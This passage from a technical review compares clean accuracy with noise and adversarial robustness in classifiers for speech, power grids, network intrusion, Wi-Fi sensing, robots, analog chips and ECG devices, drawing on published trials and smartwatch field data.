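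## Trials on robots, power lines, networks and other systems

In experiments on photographs and heart recordings, noise-augmented training usually lowered clean accuracy by a few points at most, provided the training noise resembled the test noise. Speech, radio signals and electrical grids have other sources of noise, but most trials in these fields gave similar results. However, a power-line classifier and a simulated car did worse after robust training even under disturbed conditions.

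### Speech in background noise

In *ASR Under Noise*, Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025) adapted Whisper, a multilingual speech recogniser, to Javanese and Sundanese. They trained one version on about 60 hours of clean speech per language and another on the same speech mixed with sounds such as traffic and chatter. For the test noise, they used eight kinds of sound left out of training. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the program adds many words. The table shows the results for the largest model.

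| Language and training | Clean speech | Mild noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundanese, clean training | 3.7% | 6.6% | 79.9% |
| Sundanese, noisy training | 4.1% | 5.9% | 41.4% |
| Javanese, clean training | 21.1% | 28.5% | 100.8% |
| Javanese, noisy training | 22.5% | 27.1% | 115.0% |

In Sundanese, noise training adds 0.4 points of error on clean speech (c) and removes 38.5 points in heavy noise (g), so it reduces errors overall once about 1% of recordings are that noisy. In mild noise it removes only 0.7 points, and the break-even share rises to about 35%. In Javanese, the break-even share for mild noise is about half. The noise-trained model does worse in heavy noise, but this matters little in practice because both models have error rates above 100% and are useless there.

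Smaller models lost more on clean speech. In Sundanese, the smallest model lost 3.5 points, a medium one lost 1.4 and the largest lost 0.4. This fits the prediction that flexible networks lose less clean accuracy.

Pranida and colleagues apparently gave the noise-trained models no clean recordings, which may explain why those models lost any clean accuracy. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) describes a test of this explanation on a model that marks the boundaries between words. The researchers varied the share of training clips that they passed through simulated telephone lines. The model's timing on clean speech did not change when they degraded up to 75% of the clips. When they degraded every clip, its average error on one clean collection rose from 10.5 to 11.0 milliseconds, and its timing on telephone speech improved no further.

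The same trial shows that simulation can overstate the benefit. Training on simulated lines reduced the timing error by 4.6 milliseconds on the types of speech compression used in training and by 4.0 milliseconds on two other types, but by only 1.3 milliseconds on recordings of real telephone calls.

Training with added noise can also improve performance on clean speech, as it did on clean ECGs in some small studies. In *Noisy Disentanglement with Tri-stage Training for Noise-Robust Speech Recognition* (2025), adding simulated noise to 100 hours of English training speech lowered the word error rate on two standard test sets, one cleaner and one more difficult. Whisper had already been trained on many languages before Pranida and colleagues adapted it, so the extra variety was probably less necessary.

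Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, found a similar improvement with short spoken commands, but it did not carry over to a different speech collection. They trained 40 networks of various designs and sizes on clean commands, then trained them again with vehicle sounds, explosions and gunshots mixed in. All noisy tests had an SNR of 5 dB. The table gives error rates for the best networks.

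| Test | Clean training | Noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean commands | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Similar noise, new recordings | 15.0% | 5.5% |
| Noise from another collection | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Clean commands from another collection | 2.8% | 5.4% |

On the original collection, noise training raises accuracy by 0.6 points without noise (c = −0.6) and by 9.5 points with noise (g = 9.5). On the other collection, it lowers accuracy without noise by 2.6 points (c = 2.6). Baranger and Maison attribute this loss to unfamiliar speakers, but the original test set also contained only speakers absent from training. Differences in microphones or recording conditions are therefore probably part of the cause. A developer who measures c only on recordings from the same source as the training data could miss such a loss.

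The average results over all 40 networks were less favourable than those for the best ones. Baranger and Maison add the change in clean accuracy to the change in noisy accuracy, which is g − c in this report's terms. The sum averaged 15 points for similar noise but only 1 point for noise from another collection. If the average network lost any clean accuracy, its break-even share for that noise could be close to half.

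Noise that depends on the class causes a different problem. *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (2026) reports that a speech classifier trained on such data was much more accurate on noisy recordings than on clean ones, because it had learned to recognise the noise. Adding the noise of every other class to each training recording closed the gap. A hospital that records most of its seriously ill patients on a noisy ward could have the same problem. A large g would then be misleading, because it would disappear once healthy patients were recorded on that ward too.

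### Power lines, where mild noise left little to gain

Noise training failed in a trial on electrical faults. In *Multi-resolution perceiver-based residual attention for explainable fault diagnosis in power transmission systems*, Wani, Abinaya and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise types of short circuit in a simulated grid with seven transmission lines. The network's input is a short window of 42 current and voltage signals. They then added Gaussian noise to the test signals.

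| Test noise | Standard model | Noise-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.23% | not reported |
| 30 dB | 93.23% | not reported |
| 20 dB | 92.93% | 87.48% |
| 10 dB | 84.39% | not reported |

The noise-trained model was trained on noise at 50, 30 and 20 dB, yet at 20 dB it scored 5.45 points lower than the standard model, so g is negative. Wani and colleagues do not give the score needed to calculate c. But noise at 20 dB has a hundredth of the signal's power and barely affected the standard model, so the noise-trained model probably lost about 5 points on clean signals too.

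Training on noise had little room to improve accuracy at 20 dB, because the standard model lost only 0.3 points there and such training would not normally raise accuracy above the clean score. A fairer test would have trained and tested the model at 10 dB, where the standard model lost almost 9 points.

Wani and colleagues think the dataset was too small for the network to handle the added variation. This is possible, but in several speech and ECG trials noise helped most when data were scarce. Chance may also have contributed. The standard model averages 96.47% in their main comparison and 93.23% in the noise test, an unexplained difference of about 3 points, so training runs may vary considerably.

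Accuracy is also a poor measure for this task, because about 85% of the samples contain no fault. The standard model at 10 dB does no better than a program that always reports "no fault", and the noise-trained model at 20 dB does only slightly better. The trial gives a reason not to add noise to training data by default, but it is weak evidence of an unavoidable trade-off.

### Network traffic and Wi-Fi signals

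A network intrusion detector sorts connections into normal traffic and types of attack. Its developer can say in advance which input features are open to disturbance, because an attacker can change some, such as port numbers and packet sizes, but has no direct control over others, such as how many bytes the server sends back.

In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) fine-tuned large language models to classify connections from text descriptions of their features. The training data included one clean and two noisy copies of each example, with noise only in the features that an attacker controls. Randomized smoothing added noise again when the models were in use.

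The next table shows certified accuracy for one model on HIKARI-2021, a dataset of encrypted traffic with three classes. Certified accuracy is the share of connections that the detector classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change smaller than 0.05 would alter the answer. Noise strength is the standard deviation of the noise in each affected feature.

| Noise strength | Noise on the 25 controllable features | Noise on all 82 features |
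|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 81% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 33% |

A score of 33% is no better than guessing. In the table, the harm from noise seems to depend on its location as well as its amount, as in the two-feature example. The model scores 100% with noise of strength 1.0 on 25 features, which has a total variance of 25, but 81% with noise of strength 0.5 on 82 features, which has a total variance of only 20.5.

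Accuracy probably fell to 33% mainly because the model had not been trained with noise on the other 57 features. When Li trained a model with noise on all features, it scored 99% with noise of strength 0.25 on all of them, so the fall does not show that noise on those 57 features is inherently more harmful. Image classifiers trained on one type of disturbance similarly failed on others.

A more direct test used CIC-IDS-2018, a dataset in which attackers control 14 of 25 features. One model scored 76% with noise on those 14 features. With equally strong noise on 14 randomly chosen features, it scored about 26 points lower, averaged over ten random selections. Only the choice of features differed, so that must explain the difference in scores.

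In this collection, Li reports a small drop in accuracy on clean traffic, from about 84% before noise training to 82% for the smoothed version of the same model at strength 0.25. The model's certified accuracy rose from 21% to 76%. On a third collection, the same method gave a certified accuracy of only 4% until Li doubled the number of noisy training copies, which raised it to 76%. A poor result after noise training can therefore mean that the model was trained on too few noisy examples.

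Restricting the disturbance to what is physically possible also changed the results for Wi-Fi sensing. People alter the radio signals in a room as they move, and a classifier can use these changes to recognise an activity or identify the person. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tested five network designs on recordings from a laboratory and from ordinary homes and offices. They trained the defences for disturbances at 20 dB and then attacked them at 10 dB, where the disturbance has ten times the power.

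| Task and place | Standard, clean (F1) | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked | Smoothing, clean | Smoothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, laboratory | 97.0% | 95.2% | 36.3% | 93.7% | 28.6% |
| Activity, homes and offices | 87.0% | 84.4% | 9.0% | 77.8% | 22.5% |
| Identity, laboratory | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| Identity, homes and offices | 99.9% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

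The figures are averages over the five designs. Compared with the standard networks, adversarial training seems to lower clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and smoothing seems to lower it by up to 9. These losses are approximate because the standard scores are F1 and the others are accuracies. The gain under noise is unknown because Gopalakrishnan and Hailes do not report how the standard networks perform under the same attack. In a separate test with somewhat weaker attacks at 10 dB, about 59% of attacks on activity recognition succeeded against standard networks, so it is not clear that the defences helped much on that task.

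The high scores for identity are also weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Accuracy was 99.9% under attack and 95.8% without one, which makes little sense if both figures count correct answers. For this task the attacker had to make the network name a particular wrong person, and the score under attack probably counts any other answer, even a wrong one, as a success for the defence. Even the standard networks resisted most of these attacks.

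Gopalakrishnan and Hailes then limited the attacks to changes that vary as smoothly over time and frequency as real radio signals do. On recordings from homes and offices, the attacks' average success rate against standard activity classifiers fell from 75% to 19%. Much of the classifiers' apparent fragility therefore came from disturbances that could hardly occur in a room. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes altered stored recordings, so a test with an actual transmitter could give different results.

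### Robots

One error by a robot can make the next more likely. If a car steers slightly wrong, for example, its next camera image shows the road from an unusual angle, which is harder to classify correctly. Even when errors are independent, rare ones add up over many decisions. If a drive involves 1,000 decisions and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash, about 63% of drives end in a crash. A small loss of clean accuracy can therefore matter more for a robot than for a program that sorts photographs.

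A 2021 study led by Mathias Lechner concluded that adversarial training was not ready for robots. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods changed this conclusion. Across 456 models, they tried larger networks, transformers, smoother activation functions (the curves that shape each neuron's output), different training settings, and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

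In the driving trial, Lechner and colleagues trained networks to steer from camera images taken in summer and winter, then tested each one on 400 simulated drives, half in those seasons and half in autumn or at night. Most of the standard networks completed all 200 summer and winter drives without leaving the road. None of the networks trained against large attacks drove safely. Adversarial training also caused more crashes in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. For an ordinary change of season, g was negative, but the drives included no attacks, so they did not measure the gain that adversarial training is meant to produce.

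A navigation trial used certified training, which guarantees that a robot never drives forward when its laser scanner detects an obstacle. For the largest network, the mildest guarantee lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 78.7%, and the strictest lowered it to 53.9%. Earlier tests on a physical robot suggested that the robot needs an accuracy of at least 80%. No break-even share can be calculated because the benefit is a guarantee, not a score under noise. An operator might accept some loss of accuracy to rule out collisions, but a robot that chooses the wrong direction nearly half the time would be of little use.

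The results for gesture recognition were more encouraging. A network classified a person's gestures as commands to start the robot, stop it or leave it idle. Lechner and colleagues measured clean accuracy on 459 new images and robust accuracy on the validation images under attacks of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
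| ResNet-50, attacks of size 1 | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-50, attacks of size 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Small transformer, standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Largest transformer, standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Largest transformer, attacks of size 8 and weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

For ResNet-50, training against attacks of size 4 lowers clean accuracy by 25 points and raises accuracy under attack by 75, so the break-even share of attacked images is about 25%. The largest transformer with weight perturbation scores 3 points higher on clean images than its standard version, but that difference is within the variation between training runs. It scores about 5 points lower on clean images than the small transformer, which is the best standard network, and 89 points higher under attack, so its break-even share is only about 6%. These shares are rough because the clean and attacked images came from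 different sets.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the newer methods improved the trade-off by a few points, but that the remaining loss of performance was about ten times as large as this improvement. The driving trial fits this conclusion well, but the largest gesture network is a clear exception. Lechner and colleagues suggest that still larger transformers and better training might close the gap. The later ImageNet results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this, but classifying separate photographs does not test whether a car stays on the road.

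### Analog chips, where the noise is in the model

An analog chip stores each weight of a network as the electrical conductance of a memory device. This can save energy, but circuit noise, manufacturing differences and gradual drift disturb the stored values. The input x may be perfectly clean, yet the chip computes

f(x, w + noise) instead of f(x, w)

where w stands for the weights. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with fresh random noise on the weights at each training step. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each group, because the chip has to fit all the weights into a fixed range of conductance. A network therefore cannot drown out the noise by making all its weights larger. It has to find weights that can change a little without changing the answers.

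| Noise on weights in training | No noise in use | Noise of 0.03 | Noise of 0.05 | Noise of 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 72.0% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

Training at a noise level of 0.05 lowers accuracy without noise by 0.6 points and raises accuracy by 14.2 points when the same noise is present in use, so the break-even share is about 4%. This share is less useful for a chip than for a watch, because every input to a noisy analog chip passes through disturbed weights. Accuracy without noise therefore matters only if the developer might also run the network on a digital chip.

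At every noise level tested, the best training noise was somewhat stronger than the noise in use, whereas in the digit experiments of Tahmassebpur and colleagues the best training level was close to the test level. On another image collection, Jacobson and colleagues found that matching the training noise to the noise in use gave the best accuracy on the training images, while stronger training noise gave the best accuracy on new images, apparently because the extra noise reduces overfitting.

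They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, much as adversarial training shifts the input. A mild version raised accuracy from 79.3% to 81.2% without noise and from 56.2% to 64.4% at a noise level of 0.05. The strongest version lowered accuracy to 72.3% and 50.9% respectively.

Simulations of two real types of memory showed how much the choice of training method depends on the hardware. On resistive memory, which is noisy, training with random noise of 0.05 raised accuracy from 65.6% to 74.0%. On a type of flash memory with about a tenth of the error, the same training lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 78.7%, while a mild version of the worst-case method raised it to 80.3%.

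## Denoisers, quality checks and mixed models

In the two-feature example, a classifier that changed its weights whenever the input was noisy lost no clean accuracy. Developers have tried to get the same benefit with real inputs by running a standard and a robust model side by side, by cleaning noisy recordings before classifying them, and by rejecting the worst ones. The success of these methods depends largely on how reliably the system detects noisy inputs and its own wrong answers.

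### Mixing a standard and a robust model

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, run both models on every image and combine their output probabilities. For each class,

mixed probability = (1 − α)·(standard model's probability) + α·(robust model's probability)

and the class with the highest mixed probability is the answer. The robust model needs a weight α of at least ½, because an attacker can make the standard model almost certain of a wrong class.

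Such a mixture does better than one might expect on both clean and attacked images because the two models differ in how confident they are when they are wrong. The table shows the average gap in probability between the top class and the runner-up for two networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | Attacked, right | Attacked, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.98 | 0.70 | none right | 0.99 |
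| Robust | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

Suppose α is 0.6 and only two classes are in contention. On a clean image that the robust model gets wrong, the right class leads by 0.4 × 0.98 − 0.6 × 0.43, or 0.13. On an attacked image that the robust model gets right, the right class leads by 0.6 × 0.77 − 0.4 × 0.99, or 0.07, so the mixture is right both times. The figures used here are averages, so the mixture still fails on some images, such as clean ones on which the robust model is confidently wrong.

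Bai and colleagues also prove that the mixture keeps the robust model's answer if that model's lead stays above (1 − α)/α under every permitted attack. With α = 0.6, the lead has to be at least 0.67. The median lead was 0.93 on attacked images that the robust model got right, so the guarantee probably covers most of them.

In the full method, a third network chooses α separately for each image. It uses intermediate signals from both classifiers to recognise attacks, but an attacker can try to fool it too. In one CIFAR-100 test, Bai and colleagues trained it on attacks that did not target it. The mixture then scored 84.0% on clean images and 40.0% under those attacks, but only 23.5% under AutoAttack. Training the third network on stronger attacks raised the AutoAttack score to 32.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 80.9%.

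With a better robust model, the mixture reached 85.21% on clean CIFAR-100 images and 38.72% under attack. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) later combined the same two classifiers without training a third network. It first uses a formula with three adjustable numbers to exaggerate the difference between the robust model's high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The standard model then gives its top class a full vote, and the robust model overrides it only when its own top class leads by a wide enough margin. In the table, the scores for the robust model alone and for MixedNUTS are calculated from the published differences, and the break-even shares are relative to the standard model.

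| CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 91.4% | 0% | |
| Robust model | 75.2% | 42.7% | 27% |
| Mixture with a third network (2023) | 85.2% | 38.7% | 14% |
| MixedNUTS (2024) | 83.1% | 41.8% | 17% |

The 2023 mixture recovers more than half of the clean accuracy that the robust model loses, and MixedNUTS recovers about half. The 2023 mixture also makes fewer errors overall unless attackers have altered more than about 41% of the images. MixedNUTS is simpler to set up, and in the most favourable case it needs only about 25% more computation than the robust model alone.

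The 2023 result of 85.2% was still the highest clean accuracy among the 38 robust CIFAR-100 networks in Bunzel's comparison, published in July 2026. It is 10.9 points below the best standard network, but 4.7 of those points arise because the standard half of the mixture is weaker than the best standard network. A developer could replace that half without retraining the robust one.

Other recent designs build the combination into training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) joins a precise classifier and a more stable, distance-based one in a single network. *CEAR* (2026) trains several networks with Gaussian noise and combines their predictions by voting. It describes some loss of clean accuracy from the noise as unavoidable and uses the voting to make up for it. Hou and Liu's single network receives the attack size as an input. Doubling the weight on clean images in training improved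 a small version on both clean images and the largest attacks, while a larger version gained 0.4 points on clean images and lost 1.6 points under the largest attacks.

These results all concern attacks, but Bai and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kumar and colleagues that combined an accurate and a robust classifier to handle ordinary changes in the data. For ECGs, the success of this approach would depend on whether the robust model is less confident when it is wrong. That is worth testing before relying on the approach, because some seizure detectors became more confident as they stopped detecting seizures.

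### Removing noise before classification

A denoiser alters the recording without changing the classifier. Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Real-Time Service Model for Noise Removal*, trained one on ECGs with added baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion. One network turns the noisy trace into a clean one, while a second is trained to distinguish the result from a real clean trace, which pushes the first towards realistic output. The team then classified heartbeats from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database into five types.

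| Heartbeats | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% |
| With added noise | 25.0% |
| Noisy, then denoised | 95.7% |

With noise, the classifier labelled almost every beat normal. It recognised 99% of normal beats but only 3% of premature beats from the heart's lower chambers. Denoising recovered 71 of the 74 lost points. However, Park and colleagues do not report a score for clean beats passed through the denoiser, which is needed to calculate c. That score would fall if the denoiser smoothed away small signs of disease. The reported scores may also be too high, because the heartbeat segments overlap in time and the researchers apparently did not keep each patient's segments together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

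Their second test used real noise. Thirty-five people wore an ECG patch on the chest for more than three days while they worked, exercised and slept. Denoising raised the average F1 from 74.46% to 91.60%. Precision rose from 68% to 93%, and sensitivity from 85% to 90%. Before denoising, almost half of the beats labelled as premature were something else. The recordings contained clean and noisy stretches in their natural proportions, so the scores include any harm to clean beats as well as the benefit to noisy ones.

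Park and colleagues write that medical professionals did the classifying, but the heading of their results table refers to "each model", so it is unclear whether the improved accuracy was that of people or of software. If people read the traces, the test shows that denoising makes an ECG easier for people to read, which is useful to know but weak evidence about a computer classifier. The study also did not include a classifier trained on noisy recordings, which is the obvious alternative to a denoiser.

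The theoretical argument for that alternative is that a denoiser has only the noisy recording to work from, so a flexible enough classifier trained on noisy recordings could learn to do the same cleaning internally. The denoiser's practical advantage is that its training needs no diagnoses, so developers can use far more data. However, it adds a delay. *On the redundancy of denoising in electrocardiogram reconstruction* (Obianom, Jasim and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of between 7 and 204 milliseconds to clean one second of ECG, depending on the method.

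Obianom and colleagues argue that training a model on noisy signals makes a separate denoising step unnecessary. Their model doesn't make diagnoses, though, but reconstructs five clean ECG leads from three others with added Gaussian noise. They compared one model trained on all noise levels from 0 to 40 dB with five models, each trained on part of that range. The single model did about as well, with an average correlation above 0.85 between its output and the true leads. The correlation varied by only about 0.04 across noise levels.

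This supports the prediction that one flexible network can handle clean and noisy inputs with little loss on either, at least when the noise is easy to recognise. It is weaker evidence that denoising is redundant, because a model that turns noisy leads into clean ones is itself removing noise, and because both pipelines skipped the denoising step, so the comparison does not measure the effect of adding one.

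The result also depends on the patients. The model learned only from normal ECGs. On a small test set, its average correlation was 0.87 for people with normal ECGs and 0.59 for people who had had a heart attack. Adapting it to each patient with as little as ten seconds of data raised the average for the heart attack group to 0.82. A reconstruction model or denoiser that has seen only healthy hearts may make a diseased one look healthier than it is, and a doctor would see no sign of this in the output.

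### Estimating whether a restored trace is wrong

Kamel and Nadeem (2026), in *TrustFlow-ECG*, published in November 2026, address this danger by giving each restored ten-second trace a risk score. One network restores the trace in a single step. A second, smaller network then receives the noisy trace, the restored trace and the difference between them, and predicts how wrong the restoration is. In training, the clean original is available, so the true risk can be calculated:

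risk = waveform error + 0.5·(slope error) + 0.1·(1 − F1 for finding heartbeats) + 0.01·(heart-rate error)

The heart-rate error is in beats per minute, with a maximum of 30. Finally, the system adjusts its predictions on a separate set of recordings to match the average risk observed there.

The choice of inputs mattered a great deal.

| What the risk network receives | Rank correlation with the true risk |
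|---|---|
| Restored trace | 0.32 |
| Noisy trace | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.81 |
| Both, and the difference between them | 0.86 |

The restored trace alone is a poor guide to restoration quality, probably because a bad restoration can still look like a plausible heartbeat. The difference adds no new information, since it can be computed from the other two, but it seems to make the network's task easier. Even the true signal-to-noise ratio gave a correlation of only 0.46, so the amount of noise is a rather weak predictor of whether a restoration will fail.

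A device can use the score to reject the riskiest restorations. Without rejection, the average heart-rate error was 6.3 beats per minute. Rejecting the riskiest 5% of traces lowered it to 5.8, and rejecting 20% lowered it to 4.9, so the rejected fifth had an average error of about 12. Rejecting 20% also raised the F1 for finding heartbeats from 0.88 to 0.92. On ECGs from PTB-XL, without any retraining, the same rejection rate lowered the heart-rate error from 10.5 to 9.3.

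These tests used only artificially added noise, and the main test set came from just eight ECG records. The risk formula has no term for diagnosis, so a restoration that keeps every heartbeat in place but flattens a small sign of disease could receive a low risk score. Kamel and Nadeem report results by type of noise but not by heart rhythm, so it is unknown whether the rejected traces came disproportionately from people with abnormal hearts.

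### What a quality check discards

A quality check applies the same principle before classification. If it accepts a share k of the recordings, then

overall accuracy = k·(accuracy on accepted) + (1 − k)·(accuracy on rejected)

If the classifier does worse on the recordings that a quality check rejects, its accuracy on the accepted ones is higher than its overall accuracy. The developer can keep a standard model with its full clean accuracy, but the rejected recordings get no answer. The harm depends on which patients those recordings come from.

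Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady (2026) tested a check of this kind in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment*. The work dates from a student project in 2022. Their network takes an image of the frequencies in a ten-second ECG and labels the recording clean or noisy. On 1,602 wearable recordings that cardiologists had labelled, it correctly identified 97.3% of the noisy ones and 90.7% of the clean ones.

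They then ran it on two large collections of hospital ECGs, which they treated as clean. It accepted about 82% of the recordings in each, but the rate varied widely by diagnosis. The figures for paced beats and right bundle branch block come from the second collection.

| Heart rhythm or condition | Share accepted as clean |
|---|---|
| Slow but regular rhythm | 92.7% |
| Normal rhythm | 91.0% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 65.8% |
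| Atrial flutter | 62.9% |
| Complete right bundle branch block | 59.1% |
| Fast rhythm from above the ventricles | 58.8% |
| Beats triggered by a pacemaker | 57.7% |

The check rejected 9% of normal recordings and 34% of those with atrial fibrillation. Some of the rejected ECGs may have been noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The training data is a more likely cause. Mao and colleagues used automatic rules to label 40,000 training recordings, partly by comparing heartbeats with a template. Beats with an unusual shape match a template poorly, so the network may have learned to treat some signs of disease as noise. The rejection rate for atrial fibrillation was high even though 21 of the 24 people in the training collection had the condition and the researchers had adjusted the rules for it.

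Accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose 1,000 people each send one recording, 100 of them have atrial fibrillation, and a fifth of the recordings in each group are noisy. On clean recordings, the classifier finds 90% of people with the condition and clears 95% of those without it. On noisy ones, it finds 50% and clears 70%. An ideal quality check rejects all the noisy recordings and no others. A biased check also rejects clean recordings, at the rates Mao and colleagues measured for atrial fibrillation and normal rhythm.

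| | Recordings accepted | Accuracy on accepted | Patients found, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 89.2% | 82 | 90 |
| Ideal check | 800 | 94.5% | 72 | 36 |
| Biased check | 708 | 94.6% | 47 | 33 |

Both checks raise accuracy by about 5 points and cut false alarms by more than half. The biased check looks slightly better, although the classifier detects 25 fewer patients with it than with the ideal check. Sensitivity calculated only on accepted recordings would not reveal this difference, since it is 90% with either check. To see it, the developer has to count every patient who sent a recording, including those who received no answer.

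Asking people to try again helps with noise, but much less with bias. A second attempt may fix a loose electrode, but persistent atrial fibrillation will still be there. If everyone with a rejected recording sends a second one, and a fifth of those are noisy again, 86 patients are detected with the ideal check, more than with no check. With the biased check, the total rises only to 57, assuming that it rejects the same people's heart rhythms each time.

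A safer design would treat a rejected recording as a result that needs follow-up, especially when the same person's recordings fail repeatedly. Developers could also train the check on abnormal rhythms with and without added noise, so that an unusual heartbeat no longer predicts the label "noisy". How much either change matters depends on how many recordings a device rejects in everyday use.

### A model pretrained on imperfect recordings

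A foundation model is a large network that learns general patterns from broad data before developers adapt it to particular tasks. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) built one meant to work with noisy recordings and missing leads, without a separate denoiser. They pretrained it on about 800,000 hospital ECGs.

During pretraining, a "student" network receives badly damaged versions of an ECG, and a "teacher" network receives the original or a lightly altered version. The student learns to ignore the damage by being trained to produce the same internal representation as the teacher. Training alternates between two teachers, one for noise and one for missing leads. The added noise is strong, at −10 to 0 dB. The student also learns to match each ECG with a written description of the patient's diagnoses.

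Nguyen and colleagues then adapted the model to PTB-XL and tested it on 71 labels for diagnoses, rhythms and wave shapes. The table compares its average AUROC with those of ECG-FM, another ECG foundation model, and BYOL, a general pretraining method they applied to the same hospital ECGs.

| Test input | TolerantECG | ECG-FM | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.915 | 0.874 | 0.895 |
| Noisy | 0.912 | 0.869 | 0.883 |
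| Missing leads | 0.903 | 0.870 | 0.877 |
| Noisy, with missing leads | 0.893 | 0.861 | 0.866 |

Noise alone lowered TolerantECG's AUROC by only 0.003. The test was easier than the strength of the noise suggests, because each lead had only a 50% chance of receiving noise. About half of the twelve leads usually stayed clean, and a model can learn to rely on those. A single-lead watch has no other leads to use when its signal is noisy. On the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which has two leads, noise lowered the AUROC from 0.994 to 0.989.

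It is uncertain whether TolerantECG gave up any clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues adapted every model they compared to the same mixture of clean, noisy and incomplete recordings. They report no version of TolerantECG adapted to clean recordings alone, so c cannot be calculated. A large loss seems unlikely, because TolerantECG had the highest AUROC on clean ECGs for five of the six groups of labels they tested.

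The exception was heart rhythm, where ECG-FM scored 0.967 on clean recordings and TolerantECG 0.958. The gap in AUPRC was wider, at 0.601 against 0.530. This could be a real weakness in TolerantECG, but its AUPRC for rhythm was higher on noisy recordings (0.556) than on clean ones. Noise is unlikely to have made rhythms easier to recognise, so chance may account for differences of a few hundredths in this group, where some labels are rare. Adapting the same pretrained network separately to clean recordings and to the mixture, with several runs of each, would measure c directly.

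## Evidence from devices in use

Whether a robust model is worth using depends on the share of recordings that are noisy, and in most of the experiments so far the researchers chose that share. Studies of smartwatches and handheld devices give rough estimates of the real share, mainly for people checked for atrial fibrillation. They also measure accuracy outside the laboratory, where noise is only one of several things that change.

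### How many recordings are noisy?

Most of these studies count the recordings that a device's software could not classify. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) pools 18 smartwatch studies, many of them in hospital patients. *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* (Weidlich, Mannhart and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings from four devices, taken while 206 patients in Basel sat still. *Screening for undiagnosed atrial fibrillation using a single-lead electrocardiogram* covers about 14,000 people who used a handheld device at a primary care visit.

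Two studies used ECGs recorded further from the clinic. In *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026) asked 85 patients to record an ECG on an Apple Watch every day for a year after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. In *Automated Signal Quality Assessment of Single-Lead ECG Recordings*, Lueken, Gramlich and colleagues (2023) analysed 7,031 handheld ECG recordings of people aged 65 or over, made in German pharmacies with help from trained staff.

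| Device and setting | No result from the software | Unreadable for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Smartwatches, pooled studies | 15% | 5% |
| Four devices, patients sitting still | 14–17% | about 1% |
| Handheld device, primary care | 13.5% | not reported |
| Apple Watch at home, ECGs sent to researchers | 31% | not reported |
| Handheld device, pharmacies | not reported | 1.1% |

The middle column overstates the amount of noise because watch software also gives no result when the heart beats too fast or too slowly, or when extra beats or a pacemaker make the rhythm hard to classify. In Basel, the makers' software failed to classify 133 of 824 recordings, and cardiologists found artifacts in 57 of those (7% of all recordings). *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* describes an early study in which a watch band could not read 57 of 169 recordings, yet heart-rhythm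 specialists detected every case of atrial fibrillation in those 57.

The Basel figure may be too low for everyday use, because the patients were at rest. Weidlich and colleagues also excluded 52 of the 258 patients because they had missing recordings, and device failures may have caused some of those gaps.

The 31% for the Apple Watch at home is too high because patients chose which ECGs to send, and they were more likely to send those that the watch had labelled abnormal or inconclusive. The published figures imply that patients made about 20,000 recordings and that the watch left only about 13% of them unclassified. Even among the recordings they sent, at most 6% were labelled "poor recording".

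Differences between brands are also hard to interpret. In the pooled studies, the Apple Watch had the highest share of inconclusive results (20%, against 16% for Withings and 14% for other brands). Iqhrammullah and colleagues suggest that the watch is more sensitive to artifacts, but the order may instead reflect who took part. In Basel, where the same patients used every device, the Apple Watch had the lowest share.

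The pharmacy study comes closest to measuring recordings that are noisy but still readable. Experts rated each recording by how well they could identify the heart rhythm.

| Expert rating | Share of recordings | Share of these with atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 11.8% | 1.8% |
| Good | 68.0% | 4.2% |
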